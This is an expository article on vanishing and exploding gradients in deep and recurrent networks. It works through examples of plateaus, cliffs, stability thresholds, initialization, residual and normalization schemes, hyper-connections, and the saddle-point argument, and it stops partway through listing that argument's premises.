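# Vanishing and exploding gradients on flat regions and cliffs of neural-network loss surfaces

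## What a gradient step assumes about the loss surface

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, and training is the search for weights that make the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Most training methods are forms of gradient descent, which repeatedly finds the direction of change in the weights that would reduce the error fastest and takes a small step in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random sample of the examples.

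SGD multiplies the local slope by a fixed number to get its step, so it barely moves where the slope is tiny and can take a very large step where the slope is huge. Both extremes occur in networks with many layers and in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly along a sequence. The slope in such networks contains a product of many factors, and long products tend to shrink towards zero or grow very large. Researchers call these outcomes vanishing and exploding gradients, and since the early 1990s they have blamed them for much of the difficulty of training deep and recurrent networks. Judging that explanation requires knowing what a gradient step assumes about the loss surface.

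### The loss, the gradient and the update

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network fits its training examples. With the examples fixed, it depends only on the weights, and its graph over all possible weights is the loss surface. For a network with two weights, this surface is an ordinary landscape with the loss as the height. The flagship language model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters, so its loss surface has 375 billion horizontal directions and one vertical one. Landscape pictures help intuition, but they leave out nearly all of these directions.

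With one weight, the slope of the loss surface is the ordinary derivative. With many weights, the gradient is the list of derivatives with respect to each weight, each taken with the other weights held constant. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length, the gradient norm, is the slope in that direction.

The training loss and its gradient are both averages over all the training examples. Computing the full gradient at every step would take a great deal of computation, so SGD estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the examples. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out in their textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* that an estimate from 10,000 examples takes 100 times as much computation as one from 100 examples, but its sampling error is only 10 times smaller. Taking many steps with approximate gradients usually works better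 than taking a few with exact ones.

The update is

θ ← θ − ηg

where θ stands for all the weights, g for the mini-batch gradient, and η (eta) for the learning rate, a small positive number that the person training the network chooses. "Plain SGD" will mean this rule and nothing more: no momentum (carrying over part of earlier steps), no cap on the step, no separate scaling for each weight. The length of a plain SGD step is η times the gradient norm. The steeper the ground, the longer the stride, which is roughly the opposite of what a hiker would do on a mountain in fog.

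### How far a slope can be trusted

A derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes for a vanishingly small move, but not how far that rate holds. According to *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, the gradient specifies "only the optimal direction within an infinitesimal region". The learning rate has to supply the distance, and the gradient does not guarantee that this distance is sensible.

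The standard way to see what happens over a finite distance is a Taylor expansion. For one weight w and a small move p,

loss(w + p) ≈ loss(w) + loss′(w)·p + ½·loss″(w)·p²

The second derivative loss″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Put in the SGD move p = −ηg, where g is the slope, and the change in the loss comes out as

−ηg² + ½η²g²·loss″(w)

The first-order term is always negative, so it lowers the predicted loss. The second-order term is positive wherever the surface curves upwards along the step, and it grows with the square of the learning rate η. It outweighs the first-order term when η times the curvature along the step exceeds 2.

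With many weights, the second derivatives form a square table, the Hessian matrix H, whose entry in row i and column j records how the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. The quadratic term becomes ½η²·gᵀHg, which measures the curvature along the gradient. Because the Hessian is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Along each one, the quadratic approximation behaves like a separate one-variable parabola whose curvature is the matching eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. According to Grosse's *Taylor Approximations*, the Hessian of a neural network during training typically has some large positive eigenvalues, some small positive and small negative ones, and a great many at zero, because a network with more weights than it needs has directions in which the loss does not change.

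*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) describes the gradient step as the exact minimiser of the local linear approximation to the loss plus a penalty of 1/(2η) times the squared distance moved. This sum is a parabolic bowl with curvature 1/η in every direction, so plain SGD treats the loss surface at every point as if it had that shape. If the real curvature is much smaller than 1/η, the step is much shorter than it could be. If it is more than 2/η, the step overshoots far enough to raise the loss.

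Bernstein and colleagues also measured how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. They trained networks of 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits. At ten points in training, they moved each network's weights by various amounts along the negative gradient, scaled to the size of each layer, and recomputed the loss and gradient. Both changed roughly exponentially with the size of the move in the 16-layer network, but much more mildly in the 2-layer network. The distance over which the gradient remains reasonably accurate therefore depends on depth.

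Adding curvature does not fully fix this, because the quadratic is also a local approximation. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) points out that a Taylor series may converge only within some radius ρ of the current weights, so the expansion is valid only if η times the gradient norm stays below ρ. A large gradient then requires a smaller learning rate even where the curvature is modest. How much this matters in a real run is an empirical question, and *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) examines whether local quadratics predict the dynamics of pretraining, the long first stage of training. Its quadratic omits part of the Hessian so that no direction curves downwards. This keeps the quadratic model's loss from falling to minus infinity, but it also removes any saddles.

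### The stability threshold

The number 2 deserves a proper derivation, and the simplest possible surface is enough for it. Take loss(x) = λx²/2, a parabola with curvature λ and its minimum at x = 0. The slope at x is λx, so one step gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)·x

Every step multiplies x by the same factor, and after t steps the distance from the minimum is |1 − ηλ|^t times the starting distance. Everything depends on the size of ηλ:

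- Between 0 and 1, x shrinks steadily towards the minimum. When ηλ is close to 0 the factor is close to 1 and progress is very slow.
- At exactly 1, a single step lands on the minimum. The assumed curvature 1/η is then the true one.
- Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots to the other side but ends closer than it began.
- Above 2, each step overshoots and ends further away. The slope there is larger, so the next step is longer still, and the iteration diverges.

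The stability threshold is λ = 2/η. If λ is negative, the factor 1 − ηλ exceeds 1 for any positive learning rate, and x moves away from zero without changing sign. This is the desired behaviour at the top of a hill.

For a quadratic in many variables, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector, so the sharpness alone decides stability. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold is about 22 and the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, so both coordinates converge. At η = 0.11, the threshold drops to about 18. The flat coordinate still converges, with a multiplier of 0.89, but the steep one is multiplied by −1.2 at every step, so the run diverges. After 20 steps, the steep coordinate is 38 times as far from the minimum as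 at the start.

When the loss is not quadratic, its curvature varies from place to place, so a step that starts where the curvature is low may end where it is high. If the curvature never exceeds some bound L, then any learning rate η below 2/L lowers the loss at every full-gradient step. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the short proof. Neural networks generally have no useful bound of this kind. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) shows, without such a bound, that a full-gradient step lowers the loss exactly when the average curvature along the step, weighted toward its start, is below 2/η. However, this average depends on the curvature at points the step has not yet reached.

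The derivation also leaves out mini-batch noise, and real training runs don't stay well below the threshold. Cohen and colleagues found that with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near that value while the loss keeps falling.

### Minima, saddles, plateaus, cliffs and valleys

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. A minimum is a critical point with no lower loss nearby. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as x² − y² does at the origin. A plateau is an extended region where the gradient is very small but the loss is well above its minimum, and it need not contain a critical point. A cliff is a narrow region, next to a smoother one, where the loss, its gradient and its curvature all rise very steeply. A narrow valley has steep sides and a gently sloping floor. An ill-conditioned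 quadratic, whose largest curvature is many times its smallest, has this shape.

The valley is easy to mistake for a plateau because training is slow on both. Dive into Deep Learning works through the case 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², with curvatures 0.2 and 4. The steep sides limit the learning rate to below 0.5, so each step removes less than a tenth of the remaining distance along the valley floor. The best fixed learning rate, about 0.476, takes 47 steps to bring both coordinates within 1% of their starting distance from the minimum. A rate of 0.49 takes 113 steps, and a rate of 0.5 never reaches that target. In general, the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, which is 20 here. With a ratio of a million, reaching the 1% target would take over two million steps, even though the surface has no saddle or plateau.

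### A chain of fifty layers

One small function contains a plateau, a minimum and a cliff, and it will serve as the running example. Imagine a network of 50 layers, each of which does nothing but multiply its input by the same weight w. Feed in the number 1 and the output is w^50. Let the correct output be 1 as well, and take half the squared error:

loss(w) = (w^50 − 1)²/2

The chain rule gives the gradient, 50·w^49·(w^50 − 1). The factor w^50 − 1 is the error at the output. The factor 50·w^49, the part that vanishes or explodes, is the sensitivity of the output to the weight. Differentiating again gives the curvature, 2,450·w^48·(w^50 − 1) + 2,500·w^98.

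| w | Loss | Gradient | Curvature | Part of the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −9×10⁻¹⁴ | −9×10⁻¹² | plateau |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | −0.28 | −15 | edge of the plateau |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | minimum |
| 1.1 | 6,800 | 6.2×10⁵ | 5.6×10⁷ | cliff |

The gradient's magnitude grows by a factor of about 7×10¹⁸ between w = 0.5 and w = 1.1. The curvature at the minimum is 2,500, so η must stay below 2/2,500 = 0.0008 for plain SGD to settle there. With only one training example, the mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient, so sampling noise can't cause any failure on this surface.

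Theorists have long studied similar chains, mostly with a separate weight in each layer. Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021), in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods*, call this a neural chain and describe it as useless in practice but sufficient to show properties of the loss surface that carry over to wider networks. If all the separate weights start equal, they receive equal gradients and stay equal, so a single number w describes them all. Each separate weight gets a gradient of w^49·(w^50 − 1), a fiftieth of the gradient for the shared weight, and the sharpness at the minimum is 50 instead of 2,500. This raises the limit on η to 0.04, but w follows the same path as in the shared-weight chain if the learning rate is 50 times larger.

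*Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) uses the same squared loss with separate weights, which is perhaps the simplest model in which training hovers at the stability threshold. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proves for a broader family of losses that the number of steps needed to converge from standard random starting weights can grow exponentially with depth.

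The chain also shows why a slope becomes inaccurate after such a small step in a deep network. If every weight increases by 10% from w = 1, the output of a two-layer chain rises by 21%, while the output of the 50-layer chain rises to 117 times its old value. The bound that Bernstein and colleagues derive for general layered networks comes from this same compounding of relative changes across layers.

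A gradient step from w = 0.9 with a learning rate of η = 0.5 moves w to about 1.04. At the starting point, the slope is a gentle −0.28 and the curvature is −15, so neither indicates that the loss will rise. Based on the slope alone, the loss should fall from 0.49 to 0.45, and the quadratic approximation gives 0.30. The actual loss at the new point is about 24. By Litman's formula, the average curvature along the step is roughly 2,360, far above the threshold of 2/η = 4.

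A learning rate of 0.0004 avoids that problem. It assumes a curvature of 2,500, which is exactly the curvature at the minimum. On the plateau at w = 0.5, the true curvature is smaller in magnitude by a factor of nearly 3×10¹⁴, and SGD barely moves. On the cliff at w = 1.1, it is about 22,000 times larger than assumed, and one step moves the weight hundreds of units away. Lowering η shortens the steps on the cliff but makes progress on the plateau even slower, and raising it does the reverse.

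## How gradients shrink or grow through layers and time steps

In the 50-layer chain, increasing w from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output from about 0.005 (0.9^50) to about 117 (1.1^50). The gradient contains nearly the same power, w^49. General networks have the same problem because of backpropagation, the standard method for computing their gradients.

### One factor per layer

Backpropagation starts with a forward pass, which computes and stores the output of every layer. The backward pass then starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the final output and carries this error signal back towards the input. At each layer, it multiplies the signal by the derivative of that layer's output with respect to its input. The gradient for a weight is the error signal at its layer times the input that the weight acted on.

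In the version of the chain with a separate weight in each layer, all equal to w, the weights get equal gradients because each gradient contains the same number of factors of w. The weight in layer 10 has an input of w^9, and the error signal reaches it through 40 later layers, which contribute w^40. The weight in layer 40 has an input of w^39, and the 10 later layers contribute w^10. Both products are w^49.

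Real layers take in and put out lists of numbers, so the derivative of a layer is a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j records how output i changes with input j. The chain rule still multiplies one factor per layer, and the sensitivity of the last output to the first input is

J₅₀ · J₄₉ · … · J₂ · J₁

The backward pass multiplies the error signal by the transposes of these matrices, beginning with J₅₀.

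A matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. Its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. A product of matrices lengthens a vector by at most the product of their largest singular values. If every layer's largest singular value is at most 0.9, then 50 layers shrink every error signal to about 0.5% of its length or less.

Gradients do not necessarily explode when every layer's largest singular value is above 1. Suppose each layer multiplies one coordinate of the signal by 1.1 and the other by 0.9, so that its largest singular value is 1.1. If the same coordinate grows at every layer, it grows 117-fold over 50 layers while the other nearly disappears, so the network has both an exploding and a vanishing gradient. If the two coordinates swap roles at every layer, each pair of layers multiplies both by 0.99, and the whole signal shrinks to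 78% of its length over 50 layers.

### The conditions for recurrent networks

Because a recurrent network reuses its weights at every time step, the same matrix appears in every factor. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed the common form

x_t = W·σ(x_{t−1}) + W_in·u_t + b

where x_t is the network's internal state at step t, u_t is the input, W is the recurrent weight matrix, and σ is an activation function that bends each number separately. The Jacobian of one step is W times a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. Let γ be the largest slope that σ can have. It is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid, which squashes them into the range from 0 to 1.

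One step can therefore multiply a vector's length by at most γ times the largest singular value of W. If that singular value is below 1/γ, the influence of a state k steps back shrinks at least exponentially in k. This condition is sufficient for vanishing, and gradients can explode only if the largest singular value exceeds 1/γ. The threshold 1/γ is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. If W has a largest singular value of 2, a sigmoid network at least halves the signal at every step, which leaves less than one part in 10¹⁵ after 50 steps.

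Pascanu and colleagues state both conditions in terms of the largest eigenvalue of W, but their proof bounds the norm of W, which is its largest singular value. The two have the same size for symmetric matrices but can differ greatly for others. In a linear network, the largest eigenvalue determines whether gradients shrink or grow in the long run, but this is no longer true with a nonlinear activation function. For example, suppose a network has two tanh units and both rows of W are (2, −2). Both eigenvalues of W are 0, and W² is the zero matrix. If the inputs keep the slope of tanh at 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second, both rows of the Jacobian are (1.8, −0.2). Its largest eigenvalue is 1.6, so the gradient grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁰ over 50 steps. This growth is consistent with the condition when it is stated correctly in terms of singular values, because the largest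 singular value of W is 4.

A singular value above 1/γ isn't sufficient for explosion either, because the slopes may be far below their maximum. A single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 settles at a state of about 1.92 or −1.92, where the slope of tanh is only 0.083. Each step multiplies the gradient by 2 × 0.083, or about 0.17, although the weight is twice the limit. Near a state of 0, the slope is close to 1, so the same weight nearly doubles the gradient at each step.

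### Why a reliable memory makes the gradient vanish

The analysis goes back to Hochreiter's (1991) diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, which traced the long training times of recurrent networks to the product of slopes and weights along each path that the error takes backwards. Because this product rises or falls exponentially, keeping it near 1 is difficult and requires a very small learning rate. Initial weights are also usually near 0, which makes the product tiny from the start.

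Larger weights do not cure vanishing gradients. As Hochreiter explained in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, they push the units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, made a stronger argument. They concluded that vanishing gradients follow from what a memory has to do, whatever the weights happen to be. The argument runs as follows:

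1. Some tasks require a network to hold at least one bit of information for an arbitrarily long time, while irrelevant inputs keep arriving.
2. The network holds a bit by keeping its state within one of several separate regions. In each region, the network's own dynamics draw the state towards an attractor, a state or set of states that nearby states approach.
3. Where the norm of the Jacobian is above 1, a small disturbance can grow until it carries the state into the wrong region. Holding the bit reliably therefore means staying where the norm is below 1.
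4. The derivative of the present state with respect to an early state is the product of the Jacobians in between.
5. That product shrinks towards zero as the interval grows, and the gradient with respect to the early state shrinks with it.

The tanh unit with a weight of 2 stores one bit as the sign of its state. Once the unit has settled, no sequence of inputs smaller than about 0.53 can flip that sign. The memory is reliable because a small disturbance shrinks to 17% of its size at each step. But the gradient shrinks by the same factor, and after ten steps less than two parts in 100 million of it remain.

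Bengio and colleagues tested a unit of this kind. Gradient descent could adjust the unit's first three inputs, and the rest were random noise. At the end of the sequence, the state had to be near 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the class. With a starting weight of 1.25, training succeeded less often as the sequences grew longer. They also described a problem in larger systems where one part detects an event and another remembers it. The detector has almost no influence on the final error until the memory works, and after that the gradient vanishes on its way back to the detector.

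Bengio and colleagues did not extend the proof to chaotic attractors, and they stressed that gradient descent becomes inefficient over long intervals, not impossible. The most productive objection is that reliable storage need not make gradients shrink, because a network can also protect a stored value by blocking noise. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in the 1990s, blocks noise with learned gates that control when inputs can change the stored value. Its memory units feed back to themselves with a fixed weight of 1, so the gradient through that connection is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step.

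Hochreiter compared LSTM with a standard gradient method for recurrent networks on sequences whose last symbol had to match the first. The standard method failed in every trial with ten steps between the two symbols, while LSTM succeeded in every trial with 100 steps.

Shorter paths also help. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio attributed the difficulty of learning long-term dependencies to "too many products" and added units that update on slower time scales. Some paths back through time then involved few multiplications, and the networks learned longer dependencies.

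### Three situations with one name

Researchers use the term "vanishing gradient" for small gradients in early layers, small contributions to the gradient from distant time steps, and a small overall gradient. Only a small overall gradient makes the loss surface flat at the current weights.

The squared gradient norm is the sum of the squared gradients of all the weights, so one layer with a large gradient is enough to keep the norm large. The 50-layer chain with one shared weight w shows this if its last layer also adds an adjustable number b, called a bias, so that the output for input x is w^50·x + b. For two training examples with inputs 1 and −1 and targets 1.5 and −0.5, the best solution is w = 1 and b = 0.5.

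At w = 0.5 and b = 0, the gradient for w is −9×10⁻¹⁴, the same as on the plateau of the original chain, but the gradient for b is −0.5, so the surface is not flat and SGD makes visible progress. A single full-gradient step with η = 1 sets b to 0.5 and lowers the loss from 0.625 to 0.5. Since b is then at its optimum, only the tiny gradient for w remains, and training stalls. The weak gradients in the early layers produce a flat region only after the last layer has been fitted.

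Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, may have seen something similar in sigmoid networks trained to recognise geometric shapes. The last hidden layer quickly saturated, with its outputs moving close to 0, where the sigmoid is flat and passes almost no gradient back. A network with four hidden layers began to escape this saturation after about 100 passes through the data, but one with five never did. They hypothesised that the output layer's biases learn quickly while the hidden layers still supply nothing useful, so training suppresses the hidden signals, but they did not test this separately.

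In a recurrent network, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of contributions from all the time steps. If each step back multiplies the contribution by 0.9, the contributions from the present and the previous 50 steps add up to about ten times the most recent one, and the oldest supplies only 0.05% of that total. The surface can therefore be steep, and the network can learn short-range patterns quickly, even though the gradient contains almost no information about an event 50 steps ago.

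A larger learning rate doesn't help in this case because, as Hochreiter pointed out, it leaves the ratio of recent to distant contributions unchanged. Similarly, in the chain with a bias, w would need a learning rate of more than 10¹² to move at a useful speed, but b diverges at any rate above 2.

Pascanu and colleagues tried to restore the distant contributions directly. In their test task, the network received one of two symbols near the start of a sequence and another near the middle, and had to output their order at the end. Plain SGD failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, and so did SGD with gradient clipping, which only limits large gradients. They then added a term to the loss that penalised changes in the error signal's magnitude as it travelled back through time. With both clipping and the penalty, training succeeded in every run on sequences of up to 200 steps. This is good evidence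 that the missing long-range signal caused the failures, although the penalty also changed the loss surface that SGD was descending.

A sum of gradient contributions can stay large even when most of them vanish, but a single exploding contribution makes the whole sum enormous unless another cancels it. An explosion in one layer or from one distant time step is therefore enough to produce a huge SGD step. In recurrent networks, exploding gradients can also come with a steep wall in the loss surface.

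### Choosing the size of the initial weights

Before training, the weights are random numbers, and their spread determines the typical factor per layer. Consider a layer in which each unit adds up n inputs h₁ to h_n, multiplied by independent random weights with mean 0 and variance s². The variance of the sum is

n · s² · (average of h²)

If the activation function is roughly the identity, as tanh is near 0, the average of h² equals the variance of the previous layer's sums. Each layer multiplies the variance by ns², so L layers multiply it by (ns²)^L. The signal neither grows nor shrinks on average if s² = 1/n.

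The same argument applies to the error signal in the backward pass, except that each unit collects errors from the m units of the next layer, which gives s² = 1/m. The two conditions cannot both hold when n and m differ, so Glorot and Bengio proposed the compromise s² = 2/(n + m), known as Glorot or Xavier initialization.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The sums are symmetric around 0, so ReLU halves their average square, and the factor per layer becomes ns²/2. This factor equals 1 when s² = 2/n, a choice called He initialization after Kaiming He. Orvieto and colleagues derive both rules from the same short calculation.

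Before 2010, a common choice was to draw each weight uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer then cuts the signal's variance to a third. After 50 layers, the variance is about 10⁻²⁴ of its original value, so the signal's size, the square root of the variance, is about 10⁻¹² of what it was.

When all layers have equal width, this old initialization makes the weight gradients equally small in every layer, as in the chain. The gradient for a weight is its input times the error signal. The inputs to each layer shrink towards the network's output and the error signals shrink towards its input, so their product has the same variance in every layer. Glorot and Bengio derived this and measured it in networks of up to five hidden layers. With the old initialization, the error signals shrank on the way back, but the weight gradients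 were roughly equal in all layers.

The trend in the error signals reversed soon after training began, so these rules describe only the start of training. They also describe an average over many random networks, and a typical deep, narrow network can still have vanishing gradients even when the average is steady.

### Adding the input back

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that x becomes x + F(x), where F is the layer's usual computation. The Jacobian changes from J to I + J, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. For two layers the product is

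(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

With 50 layers, the expansion has a term for every route through the network, including one that skips every F. If all the J matrices are close to zero, a residual network still passes the error signal back nearly unchanged, while an ordinary network passes back almost nothing.

This moves the typical factor from near 0 to near 1 but does not hold it there. In one dimension, a J of 0.1 in each of 50 layers gives a product of 1.1^50, or 117, and a J of −0.1 gives 0.005. With random weights, the danger is mostly growth. Suppose F preserves the variance of its input, as Glorot and He initialization intend, and produces an output unrelated to that input. The variances of x and F(x) then add, so the total doubles at each layer and grows by a factor of 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. The squared length of the error signal grows in the same way. Orvieto and colleagues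 list several initialization schemes that avoid this by shrinking F as depth increases. If the variance of F(x) is only a fiftieth of the variance of x, the total grows by a factor of 1.02^50, or 2.7, over 50 layers.

### What normalization changes

Normalization is another way to control the scale. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalization does the same for each unit separately, using the mean and standard deviation across the mini-batch. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive constant c leaves the normalized output N unchanged, so N(cx) = N(x). Differentiating both sides shows that the Jacobian at cx is 1/c times the Jacobian at x. Making the input ten times as large therefore reduces the gradient through the normalization tenfold. Scaling all the weights just before the normalization by 0.9 or 1.1 does not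 change the signal passing through. Normalization does not equalize the scale of different directions within a layer, so some can still grow while others shrink.

The position of normalization matters in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. The original design, called Post-LN, applies the normalization N after adding the layer's input x to its output F(x), so x → N(x + F(x)). If x and F(x) are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, N divides their sum by √2. The gradient along the path that skips every F is then multiplied by 1/√2 at each layer, or by about 3×10⁻⁸ over 50 layers. The usual design today is Pre-LN, x → x + F(N(x)), which does not rescale that path.

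Under Pre-LN, F always receives an input of the same size, so each layer adds about the same variance. If x starts with a variance of 1 and every layer adds 1, the variance arriving at layer l is l. The normalization divides the Jacobian of F by √l, so layer l multiplies the squared error signal by about 1 + 1/l. The product of these factors over L layers is L + 1.

| Random network with 50 layers | Factor per layer | After 50 layers |
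|---|---|---|
| Old initialization, near-linear units | 1/3 | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Glorot initialization, near-linear units | 1 | 1 |
| He initialization, ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Residual, full-size F, no normalization | 2 | 10¹⁵ |
| Residual, F scaled to 1/50 of the variance | 1.02 | 2.7 |
| Residual with Pre-LN | 1 + 1/l | 51 |

The factors in the table apply to the average squared length of the error signal at the start of training, in layers of equal width. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives a similar contrast for complete transformer blocks, where gradients grow or decay exponentially with depth under Post-LN but grow only hyperbolically under Pre-LN.

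Pre-LN instead weakens the later layers. By layer 50, F adds a variance of 1 to a signal whose variance is already 50, so these layers change the signal little and receive small gradients. *Mix-LN* (2024) reports this pattern in a language model with 130 million parameters. At the start of training, Post-LN produced severely vanishing gradients in the early layers, while Pre-LN produced healthy gradients there and weaker ones in the later layers. In the trained Pre-LN model, removing most layers after the first barely reduced performance.

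Larger models have the same weakness, which researchers call the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of equal width but different depths. The variance at the last layer rose with depth, and the deeper models' layers were less useful and more interchangeable.

*Mix-LN* calls Pre-LN the root cause, but the way a model is trained seems to matter too. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examined models with 1.7 billion parameters that began training with few layers and gained more along the way. These models used their later layers more than models trained at full depth throughout. In all these cases, the small gradients in some layers waste computation, but they do not make the surface flat, and the models still train.

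### An exploding product in a 27-billion-parameter model

Modifying residual connections can bring back the product of matrices they were meant to avoid. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the single signal running through a residual network with several parallel streams, typically four, and mix them at every layer with a learned matrix H. The direct route from one layer to another is then a product of H matrices instead of the identity, and nothing keeps the size of these matrices near 1.

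Xie, Wei and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek measured that product in *mHC* (2025). They trained a language model with 27 billion parameters and calculated how much the mixing matrices together could amplify a signal, using the largest row sum for the forward pass and the largest column sum for the backward pass. The gain peaked at about 3,000, which fifty factors of only 1.174 would produce. At around step 12,000, the loss surged unexpectedly and the gradient norm became unstable.

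Going back to the identity would have removed the danger and most of the benefit. In a preliminary test, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and the mixing matrices alone accounted for 0.022 of this. Xie and colleagues instead forced each H to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix can't lengthen any vector, and a product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic. They enforced the constraint only approximately, with 20 rounds of rescaling, and the gain of the product stayed below about 1.6. The surge disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections.

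The result fits the theory well, but the new design also constrained how the streams feed into and out of F, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixing matrices. Making these matrices doubly stochastic is also better at preventing explosion than vanishing. It preserves the average of the streams exactly, but repeated mixing can erase the differences between them. In the extreme case, a matrix with every entry equal to 1/4 erases them in a single layer.

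*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the constrained design for a full series of models. *Motif 3* (2026) also uses it but changes the weights that scale each layer's output before it is added to the streams. In the original design, these weights can range from 0 to 2, and values above 1 can amplify the signal repeatedly over many layers. *Motif 3* starts with this range and gradually narrows it to between 0 and 1 during training.

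## Saddle points and the claim that they are the main obstacle

Near a critical point, where the whole gradient is zero, plain SGD takes tiny steps in every direction. When the gradient vanishes in only a few layers, the loss surface can still be steep in other directions. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that saddle points are a greater problem than poor local minima in networks with many weights. Researchers had long worried mainly about poor local minima, where training would stop permanently at a high loss. Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddles are far more common, and that the flat regions around them can be mistaken for local minima.

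### Index, strict saddles and degenerate saddles

The eigenvalues of the Hessian show how the loss curves around a critical point. If they are all positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a minimum. The index is the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, so a minimum has index 0. A critical point with at least one negative eigenvalue is a strict saddle (this definition includes maxima). Gradient descent from a random starting point almost never converges to a strict saddle, although it may spend a long time nearby.

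If the index is 0 but some eigenvalues are zero, the second derivatives do not determine whether the point is a minimum. The loss may still fall along one of the flat directions because of its third or higher derivatives, in which case the point is a degenerate saddle.

Chains with a separate weight in each layer have both strict and degenerate saddles. With two layers, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which has a critical point where both weights are zero. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the point is a strict saddle with index 1/2, and the loss falls if both weights rise together. With three layers, the loss near zero is about 1/2 − w₁w₂w₃. Every second derivative at zero is therefore zero, so the point is a degenerate saddle. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews proofs that wider networks with one hidden layer also have only strict saddles,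 while deeper ones have degenerate saddles too, for example where all the weights are zero.

### Three methods at one saddle

Dauphin and colleagues illustrate the behaviour of different optimizers with the function 5x² − y², which has a strict saddle at the origin. Its curvature is 10 along x and −2 along y, and its gradient is (10x, −2y). A gradient descent step gives

x ← (1 − 10η)·x

y ← (1 + 2η)·y

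Both coordinates move the right way: x shrinks towards the saddle, which is a minimum in that direction, and y grows away from it. But y moves slowly, because the size of each step is proportional to the curvature. With η = 0.05 and a start at (1, 0.001), x halves at every step but y grows by only 10%, so y takes 73 steps to reach 1. If the curvature along y were −0.002 instead of −2, y would need about 69,000 steps.

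Newton's method removes this dependence by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. On a quadratic bowl, it reaches the minimum in one step. On a quadratic saddle, dividing by the negative curvature along y reverses the sign of the step, so the method climbs along y and lands exactly on the saddle point. Dauphin and colleagues proposed saddle-free Newton, which divides by the absolute value of the curvature and so keeps both the rescaling and the downhill direction.

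| Method | Change in (x, y) | Position after one step from (1, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.05 | (−0.5x, +0.1y) | (0.5, 0.0011) |
| Newton | (−x, −y) | (0, 0) |
| Saddle-free Newton | (−x, +y) | (0, 0.002) |

Under saddle-free Newton, y doubles at each step and passes 1 after ten steps, whether the curvature is −2 or −0.002.

Newton's method is also attracted to saddles in real networks. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) found that small regression networks tend to converge to saddles when the optimizer uses the exact Hessian. In 15 runs on one problem, saddle-free Newton always reached a minimum, and so did BFGS, a standard method that builds an approximate Hessian with no negative curvature. Dauphin and colleagues' earlier claim that methods which ignore negative curvature cannot escape saddles seems too strong, since BFGS steps still point downhill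 overall.

### The argument

The case for saddles as the main obstacle has four premises:

1. In random functions of many variables, critical points far above the global minimum are almost always saddles.
2. The loss surfaces of neural networks resemble such functions.
3. Training passes close to these saddles.
4. The flat regions around them slow training down.

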